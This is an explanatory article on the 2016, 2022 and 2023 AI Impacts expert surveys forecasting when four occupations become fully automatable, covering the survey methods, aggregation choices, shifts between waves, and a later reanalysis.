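# When AI Researchers Expected Four Occupations to Become Automatable: The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2023

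## What the surveys asked and how the answers were combined

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which published AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do particular tasks and jobs. The jobs include truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led all three waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

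The survey's best-known results are dates that the researchers calculated from respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three numbers for each job. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. Most of the possible mistakes in interpreting the dates involve these steps.

### The three waves

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first wave with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They wrote to researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the results.

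The second wave went to a random half of authors from the same two conferences, because another team was running its own survey and the two teams divided the list. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), people who had taken part in 2016 got the same questions they had answered before, so that the group could track individuals over time.

For the third wave, AI Impacts added four venues: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 waves.

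| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May 3 to June 28 | June 12 to August 3 | October 5 to 24 |
| Venues | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Answers on the automation of all jobs | 97 | 202 | 774 |

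The last row matters most for the four occupations. AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 15 minutes, and only a minority saw the ones about jobs. The 2016 figure of 97 is a count from before data cleaning. Those people were split between two question formats, so the first set of job forecasts comes from roughly fifty people per format. These small samples make any comparison between 2016 and the later surveys less reliable.

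### What "fully automatable" means

Respondents had to count a job as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording appears in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and, unchanged, in its 2022 questionnaire. The 2023 survey used the same definition.

Under this definition, a machine must do the work both better and more cheaply than human workers. A driverless truck would not qualify if it were safer than a human driver but cost twice as much per mile, or if it were cheaper but crashed more often. The word "unaided" also excludes a surgical robot controlled by a surgeon. The definition doesn't specify whether the comparison is with typical workers or the best ones, so respondents had to decide for themselves.

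In another respect the standard is lenient, because the questionnaire told people to "think feasibility, not adoption". Surgery would be fully automatable once machines could do the whole of a surgeon's job better and for less money, even if the law forbade it and every hospital kept its staff. Employment figures are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a forecast has come true. If surgery were fully automatable and many surgeons were still working, one would want to know what was preventing the machines from being used.

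Respondents also had to ignore any part of a job in which being human is itself an advantage, such as "being accepted as a jury member". For a retail salesperson, this presumably means setting aside customers who want to deal with a person simply because it is a person. For a surgeon, it is unclear from the wording whether a patient's trust in a human doctor counts as such an advantage or whether winning trust is a skill that a machine would have to match.

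The survey also asked about two broader milestones. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than they can. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about FAOL. The FAOL group gave much later dates, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. This may be partly because only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption.

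For narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, respondents used a third standard. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year. That standard has no cost condition, so dates for tasks and dates for jobs are not strictly comparable.

### The order of the questions

Respondents first saw a single grid with the four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Next, they had to name, in their own words, an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and give a forecast for it. After that, they reached the question about all occupations.

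This order could well have pushed the FAOL dates later, because people reached that question just after thinking of the hardest job they could imagine. Grace and colleagues mention the sequence as one of the differences that might explain the gap between FAOL and HLMI. It cannot have affected the four named jobs in the same way, because those came first. But someone filling in a grid with a truck driver in the top row and an AI researcher in the bottom row probably ranks the jobs against each other as well as estimating a date for each.

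### Two ways of asking

A random half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a job was fully automatable to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that it would be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The appendix to the 2018 paper gives the middle figure as 25, but the questionnaire has 20. Each respondent had the same framing throughout.

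In both framings, respondents give three points on a curve that shows how their probability rises over time. A consistent person would give the same curve either way, but the fixed-years framing produced later dates in all three waves. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged over both. For the 2023 wave, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) again gave the two equal weight in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

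### From three numbers to a curve

To turn each person's three answers into a full forecast, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, never falls, and climbs toward 100% with a long tail to the right. The distribution has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, and its probability density at *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). In 2016 the researchers chose the parameters by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. Because the curve has only two parameters, it usually doesn't pass exactly through all three points.

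When a person's answers fall on both sides of 50%, the fit is mostly interpolation and the choice of curve makes little difference. The choice matters much more when all the answers are well below 50%. For example, according to AI Impacts, the median fixed-years answers about AI researchers in 2016 were a 0% chance within 10 years, 1% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of about 3 passes very close to all three points and reaches 50% after roughly 120 years. Someone who gave these answers would have expressed no opinion about any year after the fiftieth, so the last seventy years come from the mathematical form of the curve. A different family of curves could pass through the same points and reach 50% at a quite different date.

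The gamma curve also cannot represent the belief that a job has, say, a one in five chance of never becoming fully automatable, because the curve always approaches 100% eventually.

### From many curves to one date

The next step is to average the curves year by year, which gives the aggregate forecast. For example, its value 50 years after the survey is the mean of all respondents' probabilities for that year. The 50% date is the year in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

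Three hypothetical respondents, Ann, Ben and Carl, have curves for a job that stand at 90%, 50% and 1% in year 50. The average is 47%. Ann's and Ben's curves are still rising, so the average reaches 50% soon after year 50. The median respondent is Ben, whose curve reaches 50% in year 50, so the aggregate and the median answer nearly agree in this case.

If Ann gives 60% instead of 90%, Ben is still in the middle and the median answer is still year 50, but the average probability in year 50 drops to 37%. If Carl's curve stays near zero, the aggregate will not reach 50% until Ann and Ben average about 75%, which could take decades more. In a larger group, if 40% of respondents give almost no chance of automation in the next century, the other 60% have to average 83% before the aggregate reaches 50%. A sizable minority of skeptics can therefore push the aggregate's 50% date well past the typical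 respondent's.

AI Impacts notes that the "median" dates in the 2018 paper are the 50% points of the averaged distribution, which are easy to confuse with the medians of individual answers. For HLMI in 2016, the median answer under the fixed-probabilities framing was 40 years, while the aggregate forecast was 45 years. Part of that difference comes from including the fixed-years answers in the aggregate.

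Averaging probabilities instead of years keeps extreme answers from dominating the result. Some respondents asked for a number of years wrote "never" or "infinity". In 2022 the researchers replaced such answers with the highest number any other respondent gave, and in 2023 they coded them as 100,000,000 years. The 2023 rule would have badly distorted an average of years, but in an average of probability curves, answers of 10,000 years and 100 million years both contribute about zero to every year of interest. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the value they chose.

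They also cleaned the data. Of the 17,793 answers to timing questions in 2023, they dropped 555 in which the probability that an event would have happened fell over time, which is impossible, and another 568 that were incomplete. Where someone had clearly entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years, they converted it. These choices can move a date slightly. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, and Grace and colleagues later gave it as 2060 after small changes to the code and the cleaning. A one-year shift between waves should probably not be taken as a change of mind.

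The papers also plot a 95% confidence interval around the aggregate forecast for the broad milestones. The interval is narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average view. The narrower interval does not mean that the respondents had come to agree with one another.

### Who answered

Between 15% and 21% of the people invited to the surveys responded. These rates are ordinary for online surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. Even so, the sample could be skewed if people with unusual views were more likely to respond.

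One precaution was to pay respondents, which was meant to attract people whatever they thought about AI. The 2016 respondents received a financial reward for completing the survey. In 2023 the organizers first tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to a random 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. As another precaution, the invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, although recipients could have worked out more about the content from the links to earlier waves.

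The organizers then used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents. In 2016 the non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which seems to understate them, but they also found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected HLMI. In 2023 the comparison covered 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84% of it.

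Most of these traits had no significant association with people's predictions. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a shortage of Asian respondents may have made the aggregate a little late. These checks used the HLMI question, so they are weaker evidence about the occupations. They also cannot detect a bias in something that nobody measured, such as a general enthusiasm for speculating about AI, though it is somewhat reassuring that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive.

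Respondents could also skip individual questions. In 2023, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The most-skipped question in the survey was the one about AI researchers in the fixed-probabilities framing, which 90.3% answered. Too few people skipped it to distort the forecast much, though the skips may be a sign that respondents found their own job the hardest to put a date on.

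The 2023 survey added four venues, so a shift since 2022 could reflect a different group of respondents. To test this, Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 sample into people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) and people who had published only at the four added venues. The two groups' 50% dates differed by 0.2 years for truck drivers and for surgeons, 0.4 years for AI researchers, and almost nothing for retail salespeople. For FAOL they differed by about six years, on a forecast 93 years away. The added venues therefore explain very little of any change in the job forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

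## The forecast dates for each occupation in 2016, 2022 and 2023

In every wave, respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable first, surgeons decades later and AI researchers last. Between 2016 and 2023, the dates for the first three occupations moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. The table gives the 50% dates, the years when the averaged forecast reaches an even chance.

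| Occupation | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | within a few years of 2035 | about 2035 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | later than in 2023 | between 2031 and 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | later than in 2023, by less than 13 years | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | roughly 2096 to 2140 | 13 to 48 years later than in 2023 | between 2053 and 2116 |

Only three of these twelve entries are exact. In the 2018 paper, Grace and colleagues print the 2016 dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. For AI researcher they give no overall date, only separate ones for people who had studied in Europe, Asia and North America, which run from 80 to 124 years after the survey. The overall date should fall somewhere in that range, because an average of several curves can't reach 50% before the earliest of them or after the latest. (About 17% of respondents had studied elsewhere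 or had no known region, so it could fall slightly outside.)

The 2022 and 2023 dates for the occupations appear only as points on charts, so the entries above are limits inferred from the order of the milestones. In their 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues list the 2023 milestones by date. Truck driver falls between deducing the physical laws of a virtual world and replicating a machine learning study. Their 2024 preprint gives both tasks as 12 years away, which puts truck driver at about 2035. Retail salesperson comes just before those tasks, so its date was the same as truck driver's or slightly earlier. Surgeon comes after solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which was 27 years away. Grace and colleagues also report in the 2025 paper that the retail and surgeon dates were later than in 2016, so the lower limits are 2031 and 2053.

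Another chart ranks the milestones by how much earlier their forecast dates became between 2022 and 2023. AI researcher ranks between full automation of labor, which moved 48 years earlier, and high-level machine intelligence, which moved 13 years earlier. Surgeon ranks just below high-level machine intelligence. The charts of the 2023 forecasts show a bar for each job from the 25% point to the 75% point, but the papers don't print those values. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone who needs exact dates and ranges can recompute them.

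### From 2016 to the later waves

A forecast date can move later even if the job doesn't seem harder to automate. In 2016 the 50% date for truck drivers was 11 years away, and in 2023 it was about 12 years away. The expected wait grew by only about a year, but seven years had passed, so the date moved about eight years later. For retail salespeople the wait fell from 15 years to at most 12, but not by enough to keep the date at 2031. For surgeons the wait was 37 years in 2016 and more than 30 years in 2023.

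The 2022 answers to the fixed-years question provide some separate evidence for the slippage. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) gives the chance of full automation within 50 years as 90% for truck drivers, 80% for retail salespeople and about 50% for surgeons. HolonIQ, a market research firm, misreads these chances as shares of the jobs that machines will take over. In 2016 the median answers to the same question, according to AI Impacts, were 95%, 91.5% and 50%. If the 2022 figures are medians too, respondents had become a little less confident about truck driving and retail sales, even though their 50-year period ended six years later.

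Forecasts for most narrow tasks also moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer waves and three had earlier ones. The forecast for AI researcher, which did not move later, therefore needs more explanation than the forecasts for the other three occupations.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of machine learning researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their respondents expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had, so the results don't show a steady shift toward later dates after 2016. Either forecasts moved earlier and then later again, or the two surveys don't measure quite the same thing. The second is plausible because AI Impacts warns that Zhang's team reworded many of the questions.

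None of the papers tests whether the changes in the job dates since 2016 are larger than chance would produce. Only about fifty people answered each question format in 2016, so a slip of a few years in the retail date could easily be noise. The eight-year slip for truck drivers is harder to explain by chance.

### From 2022 to 2023

According to the text of the 2025 paper, the forecast dates for all four occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. A statistical test in the appendix supports this well for AI researchers, fairly well for retail salespeople, weakly for surgeons and not at all for truck drivers.

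The test uses only the answers for the 50% point in the fixed-probabilities framing. It compares trimmed means, which are averages taken after discarding a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers, often a fifth at each end. Suppose five people answer 5, 10, 12, 20 and 100,000,000 years, where the last number stands for "never". The ordinary mean is about 20 million years, which is useless, but the mean without the lowest and highest answers is 14 years. Yuen's test checks whether two groups' trimmed means differ by more than chance would explain. The paper's version estimates the role of chance by resampling the answers many times.

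In the table below, a positive number means the 2022 respondents gave the longer wait. The last column is a further calculation, explained after the table.

| Occupation | Drop in expected wait, in years (confidence interval) | p-value | Drop in calendar date, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.14 (−2.68 to 2.40) | .908 | −1.3 (−3.8 to 1.2) |
| Retail salesperson | 3.48 (1.01 to 5.94) | .006 | 2.3 (−0.2 to 4.8) |
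| Surgeon | 5.92 (0.29 to 11.55) | .041 | 4.8 (−0.9 to 10.4) |
| AI researcher | 21.84 (8.63 to 35.06) | .007 | 20.7 (7.5 to 33.9) |

The paper doesn't label the units, but the differences are almost certainly in years from each survey, not calendar years. Respondents to the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire estimated how many years "will pass" before each job is fully automatable, and Grace and colleagues describe the same test for high-level machine intelligence as a comparison of the "predicted time until" a 50% chance. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were 14 months apart, so if everyone had kept the same calendar date in mind, the 2023 answers would have been about 1.2 years shorter.

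Subtracting those 14 months gives the last column. The drop for AI researchers remains large and clearly above zero. The intervals for retail salespeople and surgeons now barely include zero, so the test doesn't firmly establish that their calendar dates moved. For truck drivers, the best estimate is that the date moved about a year later, but no change is well within the interval.

Many respondents presumably answer in round numbers, so someone who would have said "20 years" in 2022 may well say "20 years" in 2023 without meaning to push the date back. If so, the unadjusted column is the better guide to changes of mind, and it does show changes for retail salespeople and surgeons. It still doesn't support the claim about truck drivers, because the expected wait for that occupation stayed the same to within a couple of months.

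The test covers only half of the respondents, so the combined forecast for truck drivers could have moved earlier even though this half's forecast did not. The paper's chart makes that doubtful, because truck driver is near the end when the milestones that appear in both years are ranked by size of drop. If a move to a later date counts as a negative drop, truck driver is among the 11 of 32 compared tasks that moved later. If the ranking ignores direction, truck driver hardly moved. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the statement that all four jobs moved earlier.

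The surgeon result also deserves some caution because it is one of 39 comparisons in the same table. About two of 39 would have a p-value below .05 by chance even if nobody had changed their mind, and the surgeon result, at .041, could easily be one of them. The results for retail salespeople and AI researchers are considerably stronger.

The drop for AI researchers is large partly because the forecast date was so far away to begin with, but it is also large in proportion. Relative to the 2016 median answers in the same question format, the drops were about a quarter of the 13.5 years for retail salespeople, a fifth of the 30 years for surgeons and more than two fifths of the 50 years for AI researchers.

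### Differences by region in 2016

Grace and colleagues (2018) break down the job forecasts by where respondents took their first degree, as a rough proxy for country of origin. They give each forecast as the number of years from 2016 until a 50% chance that the occupation is automatable, so the calendar years here are 2016 plus that number.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
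| Truck driver | 13.2 (2029) | 10.6 (2027) | 10.2 (2026) |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 (2035) | 20.2 (2036) | 10.0 (2026) |
| Surgeon | 46.4 (2062) | 41.0 (2057) | 31.4 (2047) |
| AI researcher | 80.0 (2096) | 123.6 (2140) | 109.0 (2125) |

The paper's summary is correct that respondents from Asia expected every job to be automatable sooner than respondents from North America did, although the gap for truck drivers is less than five months. People who had studied in Europe gave the latest dates for truck drivers and surgeons but the earliest for AI researchers, whose work they expected to be automatable 29 years earlier than respondents from Asia did and almost 44 years earlier than those from North America.

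The samples are probably too small for the regional differences to need a cultural explanation. Only 97 people answered the job questions in 2016. If they came from each region in the same proportions as the whole sample, each column is based on 25 to 30 people. The forecast for AI researchers is also very sensitive to individual answers because the date is so far away. Suppose the average curve for a region rises by one percentage point every four years as it nears 50%. In a group of 25, a single respondent who switches from near-certain "no" to near-certain "yes" raises the average by about four points and brings the date forward by about 16 years. Two or three unusual respondents could produce most of the gap between Europe and North America.

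Grace and colleagues tested the regional difference for high-level machine intelligence, with a larger sample, and found it highly significant, but they report no such test for the occupations. The 2025 paper repeats the regional comparison for high-level machine intelligence but not for the four jobs, so it is unknown whether the European result for AI researchers recurred.

### What could explain the shifts

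ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the change in forecasts from 2022 to 2023. OpenAI released it in late 2022, between the two surveys, and GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude followed before the 2023 survey. If these systems changed respondents' minds, forecasts for work with language should have moved more than forecasts for physical work. We can check this roughly using the same appendix.

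The expected wait fell by 6.1 years for an AI-written best-seller (p = .004) and by 5.0 years for good answers to questions that have no settled answer (p = .026). Folding laundry, assembling LEGO and truck driving showed no detectable change. These results fit the expected pattern of smaller changes for physical tasks, but others do not. The wait for a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometers fell by 3.5 years (p = .036), while the wait for publishable mathematical theorems, which involve no physical work, did not change. Surgery is also physical, and its forecast changed more than the one for retail. ChatGPT probably explains a good part of the change for AI researchers, but the survey did not ask people why they had chosen their dates, and every respondent in 2023 had lived through the same year, so there is no group unexposed to ChatGPT for comparison.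 ChatGPT also cannot explain why the date for AI researchers was already earlier in 2022 than in 2016.

Chance is the main rival explanation, because the 2022 sample was small and the test includes only about half of it. The dates for the three jobs other than AI researcher were later in 2022 than in 2016, and at least two of them then moved part of the way back toward their 2016 values. This could happen if the 2022 sample contained more skeptics than usual by chance. The test accounts for the small sample, and it makes pure chance an unlikely explanation for the change in the AI researcher date. However, the size of that change is very uncertain, at anywhere from about 9 to 35 years.

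The added venues made almost no difference to the job dates, but the regional mix of respondents also changed. Among people who had studied in Asia, Europe or North America and answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, the share from Asia rose from 36% in 2016 to 41% in 2023, and the share from North America fell from 34% to 27%. As a rough estimate, applying the 2023 mix to the 2016 regional dates brings the date for AI researchers forward by about a year and a half and changes the other three by about half a year or less. This effect is far too small to explain the drop for AI researchers, and it can't explain why the other dates moved later.

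Two other differences between the 2022 and 2023 waves are harder to check. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023, so those who reached any given question in 2022 may have been more patient or more interested. Following the same individuals would be the most direct way to separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. The 2022 wave made this possible for returning respondents, but the published comparisons of the job forecasts all use whole samples.

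## Why AI researcher came last, and how far that depends on the wording

AI researcher came last of the four occupations that the surveys named, but respondents expected some other jobs to take longer. According to AI Impacts, in the 2016 fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait for a 50% chance of automation was 50 years for AI researcher, 90 years for full automation of labor (FAOL) and 100 years for the write-in occupation, which each respondent named as likely to be among the last.

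The figures for the write-in occupation and FAOL are in an impossible order, because occupations can't all become automatable before one of them does. If the same people had answered both questions consistently, the median for FAOL would have been at least 100 years. The regional figures in Grace and colleagues' 2018 paper contain a similar anomaly. Among respondents who had studied in Asia, the 50% point was 104 years for FAOL and 109 years for AI researcher. Presumably some people didn't check their later answers against their earlier ones. With dates this far away, a difference of five or ten years means very little.

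The 40-year gap between AI researcher and FAOL in the 2016 medians is harder to dismiss. Respondents evidently didn't expect machines that can do AI research to take over the remaining jobs soon afterward. Answers to a question in the 2023 survey fit this. There, 299 people judged the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. According to AI Impacts, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about even odds.

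### Which jobs respondents named as the last

Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 write-in answers by job family, using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Computer and mathematical jobs had the most answers (91), followed by life, physical and social science (77), healthcare practitioners and technical workers (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39).

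The computer and mathematical family includes computer scientists, so many respondents named work close to their own. They may overestimate how hard their own field is to automate, because they know the difficult parts of AI research in detail and most of them know surgery only from the outside. Surgeons might well put their own job last. But the science family, which also consists largely of researchers, was not far behind, so respondents may think that research in general is hard to automate. They had also just estimated a date for AI researchers, which could have brought similar jobs to mind.

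People also skipped the AI researcher question more often than any other in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) uses a worst-case calculation to check how much skipping could affect other questions, and the same method works here. If all of the roughly 10% who skipped it would have given a later date than the median, the true median would be at about the 55th percentile of the answers given. Skipping therefore can't explain why AI researcher came last.

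### How the two question formats compare

The table gives the median answers from 2016, as AI Impacts reports them. The middle column comes from one random half of the respondents and the right-hand column from the other half.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
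| Surgeon | 30 | 5%, 20%, 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| Write-in occupation | 100 | 0%, 0%, 3.5% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 40 | 1%, 10%, 30% (the last within 40 years) |

The framing effect grows with the length of the wait, so it is largest for AI researchers, the occupation whose date attracts the most interest. For truck drivers, both halves of the respondents put a 50% chance at 10 years. For retail salespeople, the fixed-years answers cross 50% at about 17 years, compared with 13.5 in the other format. For surgeons, the difference is 20 years. For AI researchers, one half gave a 50% chance of automation within 50 years, while the other half gave only 10%.

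This may be because respondents to the fixed-probabilities question have to give the years when the chance reaches 50% and 90%, which presumes that there are such years. A skeptic has to object by writing "never" or an enormous number, whereas in the fixed-years framing they can just enter 0%. Few people are that skeptical about truck driving, so the format matters less there. AI Impacts had earlier seen the same effect among members of the public, in most of the questions it tried out on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

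By 2023 the two formats produced clearly different results for retail too. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that retail salespeople would be automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by that year.

In 2016, AI researcher came last of the four occupations in both question formats, and by a wide margin. But the format affected how far away respondents expected its automation to be.

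### A job that takes longer than "every task"

HLMI covers every task, including those that make up AI research, such as choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI researchers should therefore become fully automatable no later than HLMI arrives, but respondents forecast the opposite order. In the 2016 medians, AI researcher came ten years after HLMI in one question format, and in the other it had a lower chance after 50 years than HLMI had after 40. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and later than 2053 for AI researcher.

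Surgeons ended up in the same position. In 2016 their date of 2053 was earlier than the HLMI date, as it should be, but by 2023 the order had reversed. This suggests that the problem lies less in AI research than in the difference between questions about jobs and questions about tasks. The same difference shows up in the two broad milestones, for which Grace and colleagues give these dates:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
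|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, people who answered about jobs gave waits between three and four times as long as people who answered about tasks. The waits were 14 years against 4 for a 10% chance, a gap of 10 years, and 93 years against 24 for a 50% chance, a gap of 69 years.

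AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. But it chose those people at random, so the groups should have held much the same views on average. With 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023, chance can't explain a gap of this size. The gap is just as plain in the raw answers, so curve fitting didn't cause it. In the fixed-probabilities framing, Adamczewski gives the median wait for a 50% chance as 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. The 85th percentile of the HLMI answers was 50 years, still below the FAOL median.

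One way to resolve this is to deny that a job is just the sum of its tasks. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable". A researcher also has to decide which problems deserve a year of work, notice when a result looks too good, and persuade other people to help. These could count as tasks too, and HLMI would then cover them by definition. But a respondent who thinks of a task as something with clear instructions and a definite end might leave them out.

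One task in the 2023 survey comes close to the job of an AI researcher. An AI system would have to take a one-sentence research question in machine learning, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. The aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance within 19 years, by about 2042. The forecast date for the occupation of AI researcher was at least 11 years later.

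Part of that difference is reasonable, because the job question has a stricter standard. In the paper-writing task, a human supplies the question, the paper only has to be good enough for a conference, and cost doesn't matter. But HLMI applies the same strict standard to every task, and its date was only about five years after the date for the paper. The stricter standard alone therefore doesn't seem to add many years.

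Alternatively, respondents may not have taken "every task" literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a very high bar and points out that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. On a literal reading, HLMI should have had one of the latest dates in the survey. Some respondents may have had something looser in mind, like the popular idea of human-level AI, which the researchers wanted the definition to capture.

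The evidence on whether the strict wording affected the answers is mixed. An earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey deliberately set a higher standard, and the median answer to its most comparable question was 2057, against 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. The strict wording probably had some effect, although the surveys also reached different people. But in the 2023 survey, the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 2050, three years after the date for "every task". These dates aren't strictly inconsistent, because human workers can't reliably solve such problems either, but the order is odd for anyone who was picturing machines that outdo mathematicians at all of their work.

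### What might account for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. They consider it a framing effect to the extent that both questions describe the same event. They also mention two differences between the questions besides the words "tasks" and "occupations".

One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. People who answered about jobs could allow for wars or other disasters that slow research down. This could explain some of the delay, but probably not all of it. Using the original averaging method, Adamczewski finds that FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, when HLMI, assuming no disruption, has already passed 50%. If disruption were the only difference, the chance of FAOL should be at least the chance of no disruption multiplied by the chance of HLMI. For the result to be as low as 20%,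 respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a major disruption before 2051. The surveys didn't ask about this, but it seems unlikely that the average AI researcher was so pessimistic.

The other difference is that the questions about specific jobs came before the one about FAOL. AI Impacts thinks asking about specific jobs has a massive effect. In 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Thinking of a particular job may well bring to mind obstacles that thinking of "every task" does not. However, the order explains the forecast for AI researchers much less well, since the four named jobs came first. If specific examples are what matters, the example of AI researcher must have affected respondents while they were answering the question about it.

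The three waves always asked about the jobs before the FAOL question, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from the order and how much from the wording. A simple experiment could separate the two effects by giving half of the respondents the FAOL question with no jobs before it. AI Impacts also ran a fourth wave in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. That wave probably won't settle the matter either, because AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the questions are almost entirely identical every year.

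In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two further explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. The first is that respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not tasks. This would help explain the late dates for surgeons and for FAOL, but it hardly applies to AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers. The second is that respondents may have answered about when employers would actually replace people, even though the questionnaire told them to consider only feasibility. This could apply to any job, but it is perhaps the better explanation for AI researchers, since respondents can easily imagine a lab keeping its human staff long after machines could do the work.

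### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to find out how much the results depend on the way the researchers processed those answers. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents his report and open-source code for rerunning the analysis.

He found that opinion about FAOL was extremely polarized. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents' curves showed a very low probability of FAOL, while a minority showed a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities formed two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The published 50% date of 2116 comes soon afterward, so it is roughly the year when the two clusters balance, and probably few respondents thought the chance in that year was near 50%. The answers about HLMI were also skewed, but they never split into two clusters.

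Because opinion is so divided, the choice between a mean and a median matters a lot. Adamczewski prefers the median to the mean that the original researchers used, mainly because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, the median starts below the mean, because a few optimists pull the mean up, and later rises above it, because a few skeptics hold the mean down. The effect is large for FAOL, where the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843, a year that reflects the number of skeptics more than anyone's expectations.

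The choice of a gamma curve mattered much less, even though it sometimes fits a respondent's answers badly. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and several other standard distributions, and the aggregate forecasts hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring about the published dates, although all of these curves still extrapolate when a person's probabilities are low.

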